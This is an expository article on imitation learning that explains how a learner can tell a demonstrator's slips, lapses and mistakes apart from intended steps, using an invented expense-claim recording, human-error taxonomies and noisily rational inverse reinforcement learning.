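# Telling a demonstrator's errors apart from intended behavior

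## What an error in a demonstration is and three ways to read it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of someone performing it. The demonstrator is the person or program that performs the task, the learner is the system that acquires the skill, and a demonstration is one recorded example of the task. Engineers use the method to teach robot arms to grasp objects and software agents to complete web forms. A language model that learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt is a looser case of the same idea. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual reason for using the method, which is that demonstrating a task can be easier, cheaper or safer than programming it, writing its goal as a formula, or letting a robot learn by trial and error.

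An error in a demonstration is any departure from what the demonstrator wanted to do or achieve, whether a slip of the hand, a forgotten step or an action based on a false belief. This definition applies only if the demonstrator wanted something in the first place. *Robotic Handling of Compliant Food Objects by Robust Learning from Demonstration* (2023) explicitly assumes this in its method for picking out the grasps that fit a teacher's intended way of working. Errors do not always spoil the result, and a step that looks odd may be intentional.

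### The basic terms and an invented recording

A demonstration consists of states and actions. A state is the situation just before the demonstrator acts, such as the position of an arm and a cup, or the picture on a screen. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, usually written τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Recordings of office work fit this form well. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 computer tasks averaging 18.6 steps, and paired each click or keystroke with a screenshot from just before it.

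The learner produces a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. There are two main ways to learn a policy. Behavior cloning trains it directly to predict the demonstrated action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning first estimates a reward function, a numerical description of what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, and then looks for a policy that maximizes the return, the total reward over a trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning allows the learner to depart from the demonstrated behavior, provided that it has some account of how people fall short of their goals.

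The following recording is invented. An employee shows a software agent how to file an expense claim:

1. She opens the finance site.
2. She clicks Travel.
3. She goes back.
4. She clicks Claims.
5. She types 118.40 from a receipt for 181.40.
6. She files the claim under Miscellaneous, wrongly believing that a rule requires it.
7. She saves a draft first, because the site times out.
8. She submits the claim without the receipt.

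Steps 2, 5, 6 and 8 contain errors. Step 3 repairs step 2, and step 7 is a sensible precaution that looks like indecision. But the recording contains only screens, clicks and keystrokes. It doesn't include the belief behind step 6 or the reason for step 7, and if the receipt was on paper, it doesn't include the figure 181.40 either.

### Why behavior cloning copies errors

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the training objective for tasks with separate, countable actions as a sum over recorded pairs of state and action:

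maximize Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum weights every pair equally, so it doesn't distinguish deliberate actions from slips. This is acceptable if the expert acts optimally, as Santana assumes, because then every action in the data is correct.

Suppose the assumption fails, and of 100 employees who reach the front page of the finance site, 90 click Claims and 10 click Travel by accident. If p is the probability that the policy gives to Claims, training maximizes 90 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p). The maximum is where 90/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9, so the best possible clone clicks Travel one time in ten. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states formally that behavior cloning estimates the demonstrator's conditional action distribution. That distribution includes errors, so more recordings of the same people give a more accurate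 estimate of their error rate without lowering it.

How much of this shows up in use depends on how the policy picks its actions. A policy that always takes the most probable action would never click Travel here, though it would still commit any error that most employees share. For continuous movements, the usual training loss is the squared distance from the demonstrated action. An average minimizes that loss, so one wild swerve permanently pulls the learned path slightly to the side. With only one recording, every step has a frequency of 100%, including any errors.

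Engineers usually test a clone, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, by measuring how well it predicts recordings held back from training. If those recordings contain the demonstrator's usual errors, a clone that reproduces the errors scores better than one that avoids them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that demonstrations may contain errors and differences in operator style, and recommends testing the clone on full runs of the task as well as measuring its prediction score.

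Chess shows the mechanism unusually clearly because some researchers there copy errors on purpose. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) asked "What move will a human play?" instead of the normal question for a chess program, which move is best. They trained nine networks called Maia on online games, one for each band of player ratings, and each network predicted best near the band it had learned from. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues present a recent successor in *Chessformer* (2026). It predicts 57.1% of human moves, and they list "capturing natural mistakes" among its uses.

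A clone reproduces some human errors better than others. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that chess moves get harder to predict as they get worse, since poor moves are more random than good ones. Clones reproduce consistent biases more reliably. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compares Maia's moves with those of a strong engine and finds most of the human biases it examined, including a strong preference for captures and checks, but not the human reluctance to retreat. Removing rare events from recordings would therefore tend to miss the errors a clone learns most reliably, because people make those errors repeatedly.

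A clone that errs may still have the information it needs to do better. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single chess network that takes the player's rating as an input, on positions where it blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal states with about 96% accuracy on average, and this hardly varied with the rating. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. So this model's blunders reflect its training objective more than a lack of information. However, Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the researchers chose positions that it could already solve at its top setting. A clone trained only on weak players might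 have much less information to recover.

Copied errors are easy to confuse with covariate shift, another problem in behavior cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that the clone's own small inaccuracies lead it into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow and makes further errors. This happens even if the demonstrator was flawless. Flawless demonstrations make the problem worse in one respect, because they don't show how to recover.

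### Three readings of an odd step

A learner can treat an odd step as part of the task and copy it, or as noise and discard it. It can also treat the step as evidence that the demonstrator lacked some ability or knowledge, and work out what she would have done with it. Each reading is right for some steps of the expense claim, and each can fail in a different way.

Copying is the natural choice when the demonstrator plausibly knows more than the learner, and people do it to a surprising degree. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as a visitor, open it with a mixture of useful and useless actions. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied every useless action. Great apes drop steps they identify as irrelevant, according to *Evidence for a dual-process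 account of over-imitation*. Copying every step wastes effort on a puzzle box, but it would lead a learner that has never seen the site time out to keep step 7 of the expense claim.

When an odd step was an error, copying it makes the learner perform worse. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained the same plain cloning method on 100 demonstrations from their two most experienced operators and on 100 from their two least experienced. In simulation, the robot moved a can into a bin in 83.3% of runs after training on the experienced operators' demonstrations and 56.7% after training on the others. It fitted a square nut onto a rod in 58.7% and 22.0% of runs, respectively. Errors such as missed grasps explain only part of the difference, because the less experienced operators also took longer. Giving the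 method a memory of recent steps narrowed the gap a lot on the can task (99.3% against 92.0%) but less on the nut task (66.0% against 39.3%), so part of the original gap came from using a learner too simple for untidy data.

Discarding a step is appropriate when the step was an accident. Small children can do this when the demonstrator signals the accident. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a task in which an adult flaps the lid of a box and exclaims "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" A child passes by copying the button press and leaving out the flap. Recordings of mouse clicks and joystick movements rarely include such signals, so a learner has to judge by how unusual or unproductive a step looks, which leads it to discard some deliberate steps too.

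Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, show how common such steps are. They asked 40 passers-by with no robot experience to steer an arm that fetched a jar of topping and poured it over ice cream. Thirty-four succeeded, by very different paths. Fourteen people shook the jar slightly after gripping it, to test the grip, and 17 poured out a little first to check that the jar was over the bowl. One participant had a poor grip, sent the arm back to its starting position and did the whole task again. A filter that looks for smooth, direct movement would classify all of these actions as errors. The researchers call these demonstrations "sub-optimal in a meaningful way", and they conclude that perfect demonstrations with random noise added are a poor substitute for human ones.

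Real errors can also be worth keeping if the recording shows the demonstrator correcting them. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) describes a robot trained on everything its demonstrators did, including failed grasps, dropped objects and the retries that followed. The trained robot also retried when it failed. The evidence for this is mainly video of the robot at work, but it fits the point about covariate shift, because a demonstrator who never drops an object never shows how to pick it up again.

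The remaining reading, that the step shows a limit of the demonstrator, requires more of the learner. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes the classic illustration, an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király. Infants of 14 months watched an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. If her hands had been free, they used their foreheads too. If she had been holding a cloth around herself, they used their hands, as though they understood that she had used her forehead only because her hands were occupied. That explanation is disputed. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) varied how eye-catching the surroundings were, found the opposite of what the explanation predicts, and proposed that distraction accounts for the infants' choices. Whatever explains the infants' behavior, a learner should still consider whether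 a step reflects the demonstrator's limits.

The same situation arises with robots when a motion is physically hard to demonstrate. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people guided a robot arm and found it difficult to keep a cup close to the table. The robot's model treated a single attempt as noise. From 12 attempts together, it could infer that people wanted the cup close to the table, so discarding the awkward attempts would have removed the evidence for their goal.

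Noise and limits both give a learner grounds not to copy, but they produce different patterns of error. Errors from noise vary, whereas a person who cannot see or does not know something will go wrong in the same way next time. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model could use this difference. Volunteers cooked 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked identical. About 24% of their actions were errors, with 7.23% of actions going wrong because they confused the two ingredients and 16.78% for other reasons, such as forgetting. The model identified exactly which ingredients each person could not tell apart about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. A version that assumed almost no noise did very badly, because it attributed each careless action to another thing the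 person could not see. Even the better result came from a favorable setting, because the model was given the right way to cook every dish and a label for every error, which a learner still working out the task does not have.

The typical mistake under this reading is to invent limits that the demonstrator doesn't have. The learner then "corrects" a deliberate step, which is the opposite failure from copying an error. If the company really did require Miscellaneous for this kind of expense, a learner that attributed step 6 to a false belief would introduce an error into a correct demonstration.

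### What two blunt learners do with the expense claim

A literal copier that has only this recording opens the site, visits Travel, comes back and goes to Claims. It enters 118.40, which leaves the employee 63.00 short, and may well enter 118.40 on her next claim too. It chooses Miscellaneous, saves the draft and submits without a receipt. The detour adds a few seconds, but the wrong amount, the wrong category and the missing receipt are now standard practice, and the copier makes these errors faster than she could.

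Suppose a learner removes every step that is unusual compared with recordings of her colleagues filing their own claims. It removes the detour through Travel, which does no harm. It also removes the choice of Miscellaneous if her colleagues use other categories, but it doesn't choose another category in its place. If the whole department shares the false belief, that choice is not unusual and the learner keeps it. The learner also keeps the 118.40, because every colleague types a different amount, and it can't correct the missing receipt, because an absent step leaves nothing to delete. It does remove the step of saving a draft, because few colleagues do this, and the form is then lost if the site times out.

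To do better than either, a learner would have to enter 181.40, change the category, attach the receipt and keep the draft, which means treating neighboring steps of one short recording differently. The first steps toward this are recognizing the kinds of error and inferring the goal despite them, as far as behavior alone allows. The next are filtering and repairing the recordings and trying to outdo the demonstrator. The same problem arises with language models in another form, when a prompt or training data contains wrong examples. The last task is to check the chosen reading by asking the demonstrator and testing what the learner does.

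## Reading a recording for slips, lapses and mistakes

The two blunt learners failed on the expense claim because each applied one rule to errors with different origins. Scholars have collected and sorted human errors since at least the 1890s, starting with slips of the tongue. Their categories help in reading a recording because errors with different origins tend to leave different traces, though the match is loose and some errors leave no trace.

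### How an intention leads to the wrong action

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, to explain how a person can intend one action and carry out another. In his model, schemas control skilled action. A schema is an organized piece of knowledge about how to do something. The intention is the highest schema, called the parent, and it activates child schemas for the parts of the action. Each child schema runs when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough, and the more active the schema is, the rougher the match can be.

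Norman's main example is driving home from the university. The intention to go home activates schemas for steering, braking and following the route, which leaves him free to talk to a passenger. If he wants to stop at the fish store, he needs an extra schema that triggers at one point on the usual route. If that schema isn't active enough when he gets there, he follows the usual route home without stopping for fish.

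He sorts slips by the stage at which this process fails. Mode errors and description errors arise while the intention forms. Failures of activation include capture errors, loss of activation, and slips in which something in the surroundings or an association with another schema activates the wrong schema. The remaining slips are failures of triggering.

| Class of slip | What goes wrong | Norman's example | Possible form in a computer recording |
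|---|---|---|---|
| Mode error | The person misjudges the current situation | Typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands | Text lands in the wrong place or sets off a shortcut |
| Description error | The intention is too vague to single out one object | Putting the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup of the same size | A click on a similar or neighboring button |
| Capture error | A more familiar sequence takes over | Counting copied pages "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards | A fluent stretch of some other routine task |
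| Loss of activation | A schema fades before its turn | Staring into the refrigerator and wondering why | A missing or repeated step, or steps out of order |
| Faulty triggering | A schema runs at the wrong time, blends with another or never runs | A runner counting his steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" | A step that comes too early, or two entries mixed together |

Norman counts forgotten steps as slips, while later authors usually call them lapses. He also stresses that most slips have several causes, and many of his examples fit more than one row. For example, someone who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" may have misjudged the situation, or a habit may have captured his response.

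### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Norman set aside errors in decision making and problem solving, but the psychologist James Reason includes them. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he first asks whether the person had a prior intention to act. If not, the movement was involuntary, and he doesn't call it an error. If so, he asks whether the actions went as planned. If they didn't, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they did and still missed the goal, the error is probably a mistake, because the plan was inadequate.

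Reason divides mistakes into two types. A rule-based mistake happens when someone treats a situation as a familiar problem and then misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one. A knowledge-based mistake happens in a new situation, where the person has no ready rule and has to improvise.

His medical examples show why the distinction is hard to see from outside. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that such patients need an adjustment has made a knowledge-based one. Three of these four errors could appear on a chart only as a wrong dose.

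Violations are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of one of Reason's later books, describes how the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led Reason to study violations. An unintended slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then knowingly broke safe operating procedures by continuing their test. People also violate rules to save effort, for excitement, or because a rule is too impractical to follow.

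A demonstrator commits a violation on purpose, so it isn't an error in the sense of departing from what she wanted. Violations still matter to a learner, because an employer who collects recordings may not want such shortcuts copied. Reason also notes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

### What each kind leaves in a recording

The easiest error to recognize is a slip that the demonstrator catches. Norman observes that people catch many slips in the act. In a recording, a caught slip looks like a wrong action that is quickly reversed, for example by a click on the back button or a burst of deletions. The reversal is the main evidence of a slip, because without it the action could easily be deliberate.

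Not all slips look like fumbling. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are capture errors, which he calls strong habit intrusions. In these, a person carries out a complete, well-organized sequence from another activity. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, and six people died. Up to the bridge, a recording of his steering and speed would probably have looked like competent driving.

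These intrusions usually come from something the person does often and has done recently, with similar movements and objects. A learner with recordings of the demonstrator's other tasks could therefore check whether an odd stretch closely matches one of them.

A lapse leaves a step missing from the recording. Norman points out that if a person forgets both the action and the intention behind it, neither she nor an onlooker has much evidence of the error. This is a serious problem for a learner because, according to Reason, omissions are the most frequent type of error. A step can be lost during planning, while the person is holding it in memory, or during execution, and a later check may not reveal that it is missing.

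The learner can find a missing step only by comparing the recording with instructions or other recordings. Timing may help a little. Reason explains that people often lose their place after an interruption and skip or repeat a step, so a long pause just before a missing step makes a lapse somewhat more likely.

A rule-based mistake typically appears as a smooth sequence with no correction, and the demonstrator repeats it the next time the situation arises. Reason mentions a technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster and who habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. If someone had filmed several of his jobs, the repetition would have made this look like standard practice. Knowledge-based mistakes are likely to look less tidy, because people in a new situation work largely by trial and error.

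A routine violation can be as smooth and regular as a rule-based mistake. Consistency is therefore more useful for telling mistakes from occasional slips than for telling mistakes from correct behavior.

### How people notice their own errors

A recording will show a correction only if the demonstrator notices the error in time to fix it. In *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen (1994) used a diary study to collect nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes, from clumsy movements and memory lapses to errors of judgment. She grouped the ways people noticed their errors into action-based detection, outcome-based detection and detection through limiting functions.

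*Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) gives examples of the ways people detect errors. A typist who feels, without looking at the screen, that she has hit the wrong key has detected the error from the action. Someone can also notice an unexpected result, or check for an error she knows she is prone to, such as writing last year's date in January. A limiting function is a physical block, as when the wrong key won't open a door. If all of these fail, another person may still notice the error.

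A person can notice a slip from the action itself, because the action conflicts with what they intended. A mistake involves no such conflict, so the person needs an unexpected outcome, a block or someone else's help to notice it. A recording may end before any of these occurs. If it ends when the person submits a claim, and the finance department rejects the claim three days later, the recording contains no sign of trouble. The corrections that do appear in such recordings will mostly be of slips.

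A learner watching a recording has some of the advantages of an outside observer. Blavier and colleagues cite work by Doireau and colleagues in which observers detected mistakes more easily than slips, although people usually find their own slips easier to detect. But observers were more successful if they were experts in the domain, and a learner still working out the task is not yet an expert.

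Diaries are a poor measure of how often people correct themselves, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week, and the real number was presumably higher. Norman refused to give percentages for his own collection, partly because observers are selective about what they write down.

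### Infants and the word "Woops!"

Spoken signals like the "Whoops!" over the flapped lid can show a learner which actions were accidents. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) tested this with 20 infants in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*. Each infant watched an adult make interesting things happen by performing a series of two-step actions on objects. The adult said "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. The infants then had a chance to produce the result themselves, and overall they imitated almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones.

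The infants were selective, but they still copied a fair number of accidents. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that children this young may understand something about other people's intentions. A simpler possibility is that "Woops!" discouraged the infants from copying whatever came with it, even if they had no idea what the adult was trying to do. Either mechanism would help a learner that only needs to avoid copying accidents.

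In a silent screen recording, the nearest equivalent to "Woops!" is an undo. It is a weaker sign of error, because people also undo things they did on purpose, such as trying out a font they then disliked.

### The expense claim, step by step

Step 2, the click on Travel, is a slip. It would be a description error if the two links look alike, or a capture error if she books travel more often than she files claims. She goes back in step 3, so most observers would correctly see the click as an error. They could still be wrong about the cause, since someone who believed that claims were under Travel would make the same two clicks.

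Step 5 is also a slip, in which she swaps two neighboring digits, but she doesn't correct it. The form accepts 118.40 instead of 181.40, and the underpayment happens after the recording ends. An observer would need to see the receipt to notice the error, and even then wouldn't know whether she mistyped the figure or misread it. If she misread it, she typed what she meant to type, so checking her keystrokes would not have helped.

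Step 6 is a rule-based mistake, because she applies a rule that doesn't exist. She chooses Miscellaneous without hesitating and will presumably choose it again next month. An observer who doesn't know the company's rules would take this for competent work, and further recordings of her would strengthen that impression.

Step 7, saving a draft, is correct, but to an observer who has never seen the site time out, it looks like hesitation or an aborted attempt to submit. If she saves a draft on every claim, that suggests she does it on purpose. But she performs step 6 just as regularly and smoothly, and nothing in her recorded behavior indicates that step 7 is a sensible precaution while step 6 rests on a false belief.

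At step 8, she doesn't attach a receipt. An observer who has only this recording wouldn't notice the omission. One who has seen other people attach receipts would notice it but couldn't be sure of the reason, because three explanations fit the same recording. She might have meant to attach the receipt and forgotten (a lapse), believed that a claim of this size doesn't need one (a mistake), or known that it does and not bothered (a violation).

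### What kinds of error real computer recordings contain

The invented claim has an even mix of errors, but real recordings seem to contain mostly execution errors. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several collections used to train computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate ordinary software. One is AgentNet, the human recordings that Wang and colleagues made for *OpenCUA*. From a sample of 100 AgentNet trajectories, Hu, Li and colleagues estimate that 84.3% of the root causes of errors lay in execution, mostly misclicks, typing errors and wrong menus. They attribute this to the demonstrators knowing the goal.

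The agents' own errors were very different. Across 619 failed attempts by six agents, planning and perception accounted for 57.3% of root causes and execution for only 19.1%. In most of the remaining cases, the agent ran out of steps or stopped too soon. Typical errors included picking records from the wrong year and misreading a quantity before placing an order. When an error became evident during the attempt, it did so a median of 17 steps after it was made, compared with at most one step in AgentNet.

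These figures support treating many odd steps in human recordings as slips, but only cautiously, because the two sets of tasks differ. AgentNet's recordings are much shorter, and only 7.2% involve more than one application, whereas the agents' attempts averaged about 60 steps and mostly involved several applications. People might also make more planning errors on longer tasks.

The short delay is partly due to the method. The program that comments on AgentNet's errors for training compares only the screens just before and after each step. It could catch the click on Travel, but a wrong category or a form with no receipt looks normal one step later. If the estimate of error types depends on the same comments, it will undercount mistakes and lapses.

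"Execution error" is also a broader category than "slip". Hu and colleagues include cases where an agent selects a control with the wrong function. In one case, an agent clicked exactly where it aimed but created five events in the computer's local calendar instead of the web-based one named in the task. Similarly, a person who opens the wrong menu may have slipped or may have a false belief about what the menu contains.

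### The missing intention

All of these categories depend on knowing what the demonstrator intended. One way around this might be to describe only the visible form of an error. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, reviews one such scheme by Erik Hollnagel, which includes omissions, repetitions, intrusions and reversals. An observer can identify each of these without knowing its cause. But Bolton points out that the scheme assumes a normative plan, an agreed account of how the task should go. If the observer's plan doesn't include saving a draft, step 7 counts as an intrusion, and if it doesn't include a receipt, step 8 contains no error.

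Correctly describing an error's visible form doesn't identify its cause. Blavier and colleagues note that one form can have several causes and one cause can produce several forms.

The psychologists had information that a learner lacks. Norman analyzed only slips that someone had recorded immediately, and he tried to find out what the person had been thinking at the time. His categories describe what went wrong once the intention is known. A learner has to infer the intention from the actions, and there is a proof that behavior alone is not enough to determine it.

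The learner needs to know the intended intermediate steps as well as the general goal. Norman explains that an intention and an action can only be compared at the same level of detail. "Drive home" doesn't determine whether the driver's right hand should be moving down at a given moment, and "file the claim" doesn't determine whether a click on Travel is wrong. The learner has to infer the intermediate steps from the same recordings that contain the errors.

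## Inferring the goal with a model of the demonstrator's errors

A learner can infer a demonstrator's goal from flawed actions by comparing how likely those actions would be under each goal the demonstrator might have. Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from behavior, is based on this comparison. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a high return.

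A demonstrator's behavior doesn't determine a unique reward function because, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains, several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. The learner also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions given a reward function. If it assumes that she always takes the best action, a single error rules out her true goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption, which allows for errors: the demonstrator adds up the reward over all future steps and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that sum.

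### Noisily rational choices

Researchers call someone who chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. If Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after taking action a in state s, the formula is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b she could have taken. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. The probability of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

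Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee opens the finance site and the learner assigns equal probability to two goals, booking travel and filing a claim. A click that fits her goal has a value of 1, the other click has a value of 0, and β is 2. The probability that she makes the fitting click is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the probability that she makes the other one is about 0.12. If she clicks Travel, the probability that her goal is Travel rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If she goes back and clicks Claims, it returns to 0.5 (ignoring the step back itself). One more click that fits Claims, such as "New claim", raises the probability of Claims to 0.88. The learner has recovered from her slip without labeling any click as an error.

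This works less well if she makes the same error every time. Suppose the learner has three short recordings, each ending just after she clicks Travel out of habit, although she wanted Claims. The formula treats the clicks as independent evidence, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of Travel by e², about 7.4. After three clicks, the odds are about 403 to 1 for the false goal.

The learner can allow for this with an error model, an explicit assumption about how her actions depart from the best ones. Say there is a 10% chance that she has a habit that makes her click Travel 90% of the time, whatever her goal. The probability of three Travel clicks is then:

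- if she wants Travel: 0.9 × 0.881³ + 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.688
- if she wants Claims: 0.9 × 0.119³ + 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.074

The odds fall to about 9 to 1, still in favor of the wrong goal. More recordings of the same click no longer raise the odds, which are about 8 to 1 after ten recordings.

The error model helps much more if the recordings include her corrections. If she clicks Claims after each wrong click, the plain formula gives even odds, because the two clicks in each pair cancel out. With the habit in the model, the wrong clicks count for less than the corrections, and the odds are about 44 to 1 for Claims if the habit affects only her first click.

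The formula also implies that people rarely make serious errors. At β = 2, an action worth 3 less than the best one is only about 0.25% as likely. This describes many slips and lapses poorly. For example, the Welsh bus driver who followed his usual route to a low bridge made a very serious error that was easy to make.

### Fitting β to the person

Many researchers fix β at 1 or some other value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether β is worth measuring. They gave a real or simulated person a known reward function and asked for demonstrations of it. They then chose the β that made those demonstrations most probable and used it to infer unknown rewards. In simulated grid mazes, the fitted value worked about as well as the true one. When the demonstrators were very erratic, it worked much better than the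 default of 1.

Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. In the finance site example, a learner that assumes β = 5 assigns Travel a probability of 99.3% after one wrong click, and odds of about 3.3 million to 1 after three. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the demonstrator is flawless, a low β still leaves the true reward function among the best explanations, but the learner is less sure of it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

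Fitting β can also partly make up for biases that aren't random. It improved results for simulated people who neglected the future or cared mainly about the most intense moments, but made no difference for those who were too optimistic about their chances. In most of these cases, a learner that knew the exact bias still did much better.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who demonstrated routes with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β again improved on the default. When the same people only had to choose the better of two routes, they made few errors, and fitting β mattered less. A person's β therefore describes how well she does a particular task with a particular interface. The main practical obstacle to fitting β is that the demonstrator has to adopt a goal someone else has chosen. An office could come close to this by asking her to file a practice claim.

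### False beliefs, temptation and inattention

A single number for noise can't represent an employee who always files under Miscellaneous because she wrongly believes a rule requires it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers a person's preferences together with her beliefs and biases. Given what she did, the model computes the probability of many combinations of what she likes, what she believes, how strongly she discounts delayed rewards, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how noisy her choices are.

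Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the discounting. People who discount this way make plans and then abandon them. For example, with k = 1 and d in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

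The paper's main example is Alice, a fictional character looking for lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Another branch of the donut store was closer to where she started, so the route makes little sense if she wanted donuts all along. Under the model, two explanations are plausible if she knows which places are open and both branches are equally good. Either her choices are very noisy, or she wanted to go to the café and didn't foresee the temptation. In the second case, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not by so much that she could have resisted them.

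A second character, Beth, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the tempting branch. She may be exercising self-control or, if there is a closed noodle shop along her route, she may have been heading there because she thought it was open. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes in their own words, most of the answers fitted categories in the model, including false beliefs.

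Fifty people also judged where a character preferred to eat after seeing three of the character's lunches, two at the donut store and one at the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the character prefers donuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54% of the judges also chose the café. This shows that inferred preferences can differ from the most frequent choice, but it is weak evidence that the inference is correct. The character was fictional, so there was no real preference to check against, and the judges were close to evenly split, with a margin of error of 7 points.

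A learner with this type of model could consider that the employee wants to follow the rules but has a false belief about what they require. The learner could do this only if someone had included that belief among the possibilities.

A person may also plan well but overlook something. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to plan as though ice weren't there. They gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning procedure 100 of the driver's trips and the true rewards, and let it adjust the noise, the discounting and an extra reward for driving on ice between traffic cones. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver, sometimes missed the destination, and mostly visited one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. At least in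 this case, these adjustments could not reproduce the behavior of a driver who fails to notice ice.

Their own method estimates what a driver tends to overlook. In simulation, it recovered biases about ice and cones well, but it was less accurate about parked cars, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers mostly attended to them whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator, the method needed about 12 minutes of driving. It also assumes that the learner already knows the rewards and can infer the error from them, whereas a learner watching someone file an expense claim may not know either the goal or the error.

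### Plans that fail can still reveal the goal

People often go wrong because they don't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled this with a simulated planner that searches a limited number of the situations it could reach, carries out the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out. An observer keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit each new move.

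They tested the method on a maze game in which a player wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021), a follow-up using the same game, describes a player who wants the red gem and has one key. He uses it on the first of two doors instead of collecting the other keys first, which puts the gem out of reach. People who watched recognized his goal as soon as he opened the first door. A noisily rational model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and gave a higher probability to the yellow one, which he could still reach without a key. A model that assumes limited planning matched people's judgments, because a short-sighted player who wants the red gem might well waste a key on that door.

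In a pilot by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, eight people judged ten recordings of the game. The limited-planning model's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the participants' judgments, compared with 0.51 for the noisily rational model. In one recording, the player turns back for a key he should have picked up earlier. The noisily rational model kept assigning a higher probability to the wrong gem afterward, because it models undoing a move as ordinary noise.

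The accuracy results are less one-sided. After a quarter of each recording, the limited-planning model ranked the correct goal first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the noisily rational model. After three quarters, the figures were 74% and 80%. But the noisily rational model had an unfair advantage because it was given advance information about which situations would come up. Without that information, its calculations for this game never finished, and its accuracy was no better than chance. The limited-planning model had an advantage too, because the flawed recordings came from a planner just like the one it assumes. It still identified 79% of the goals of five real players after three quarters of their recordings.

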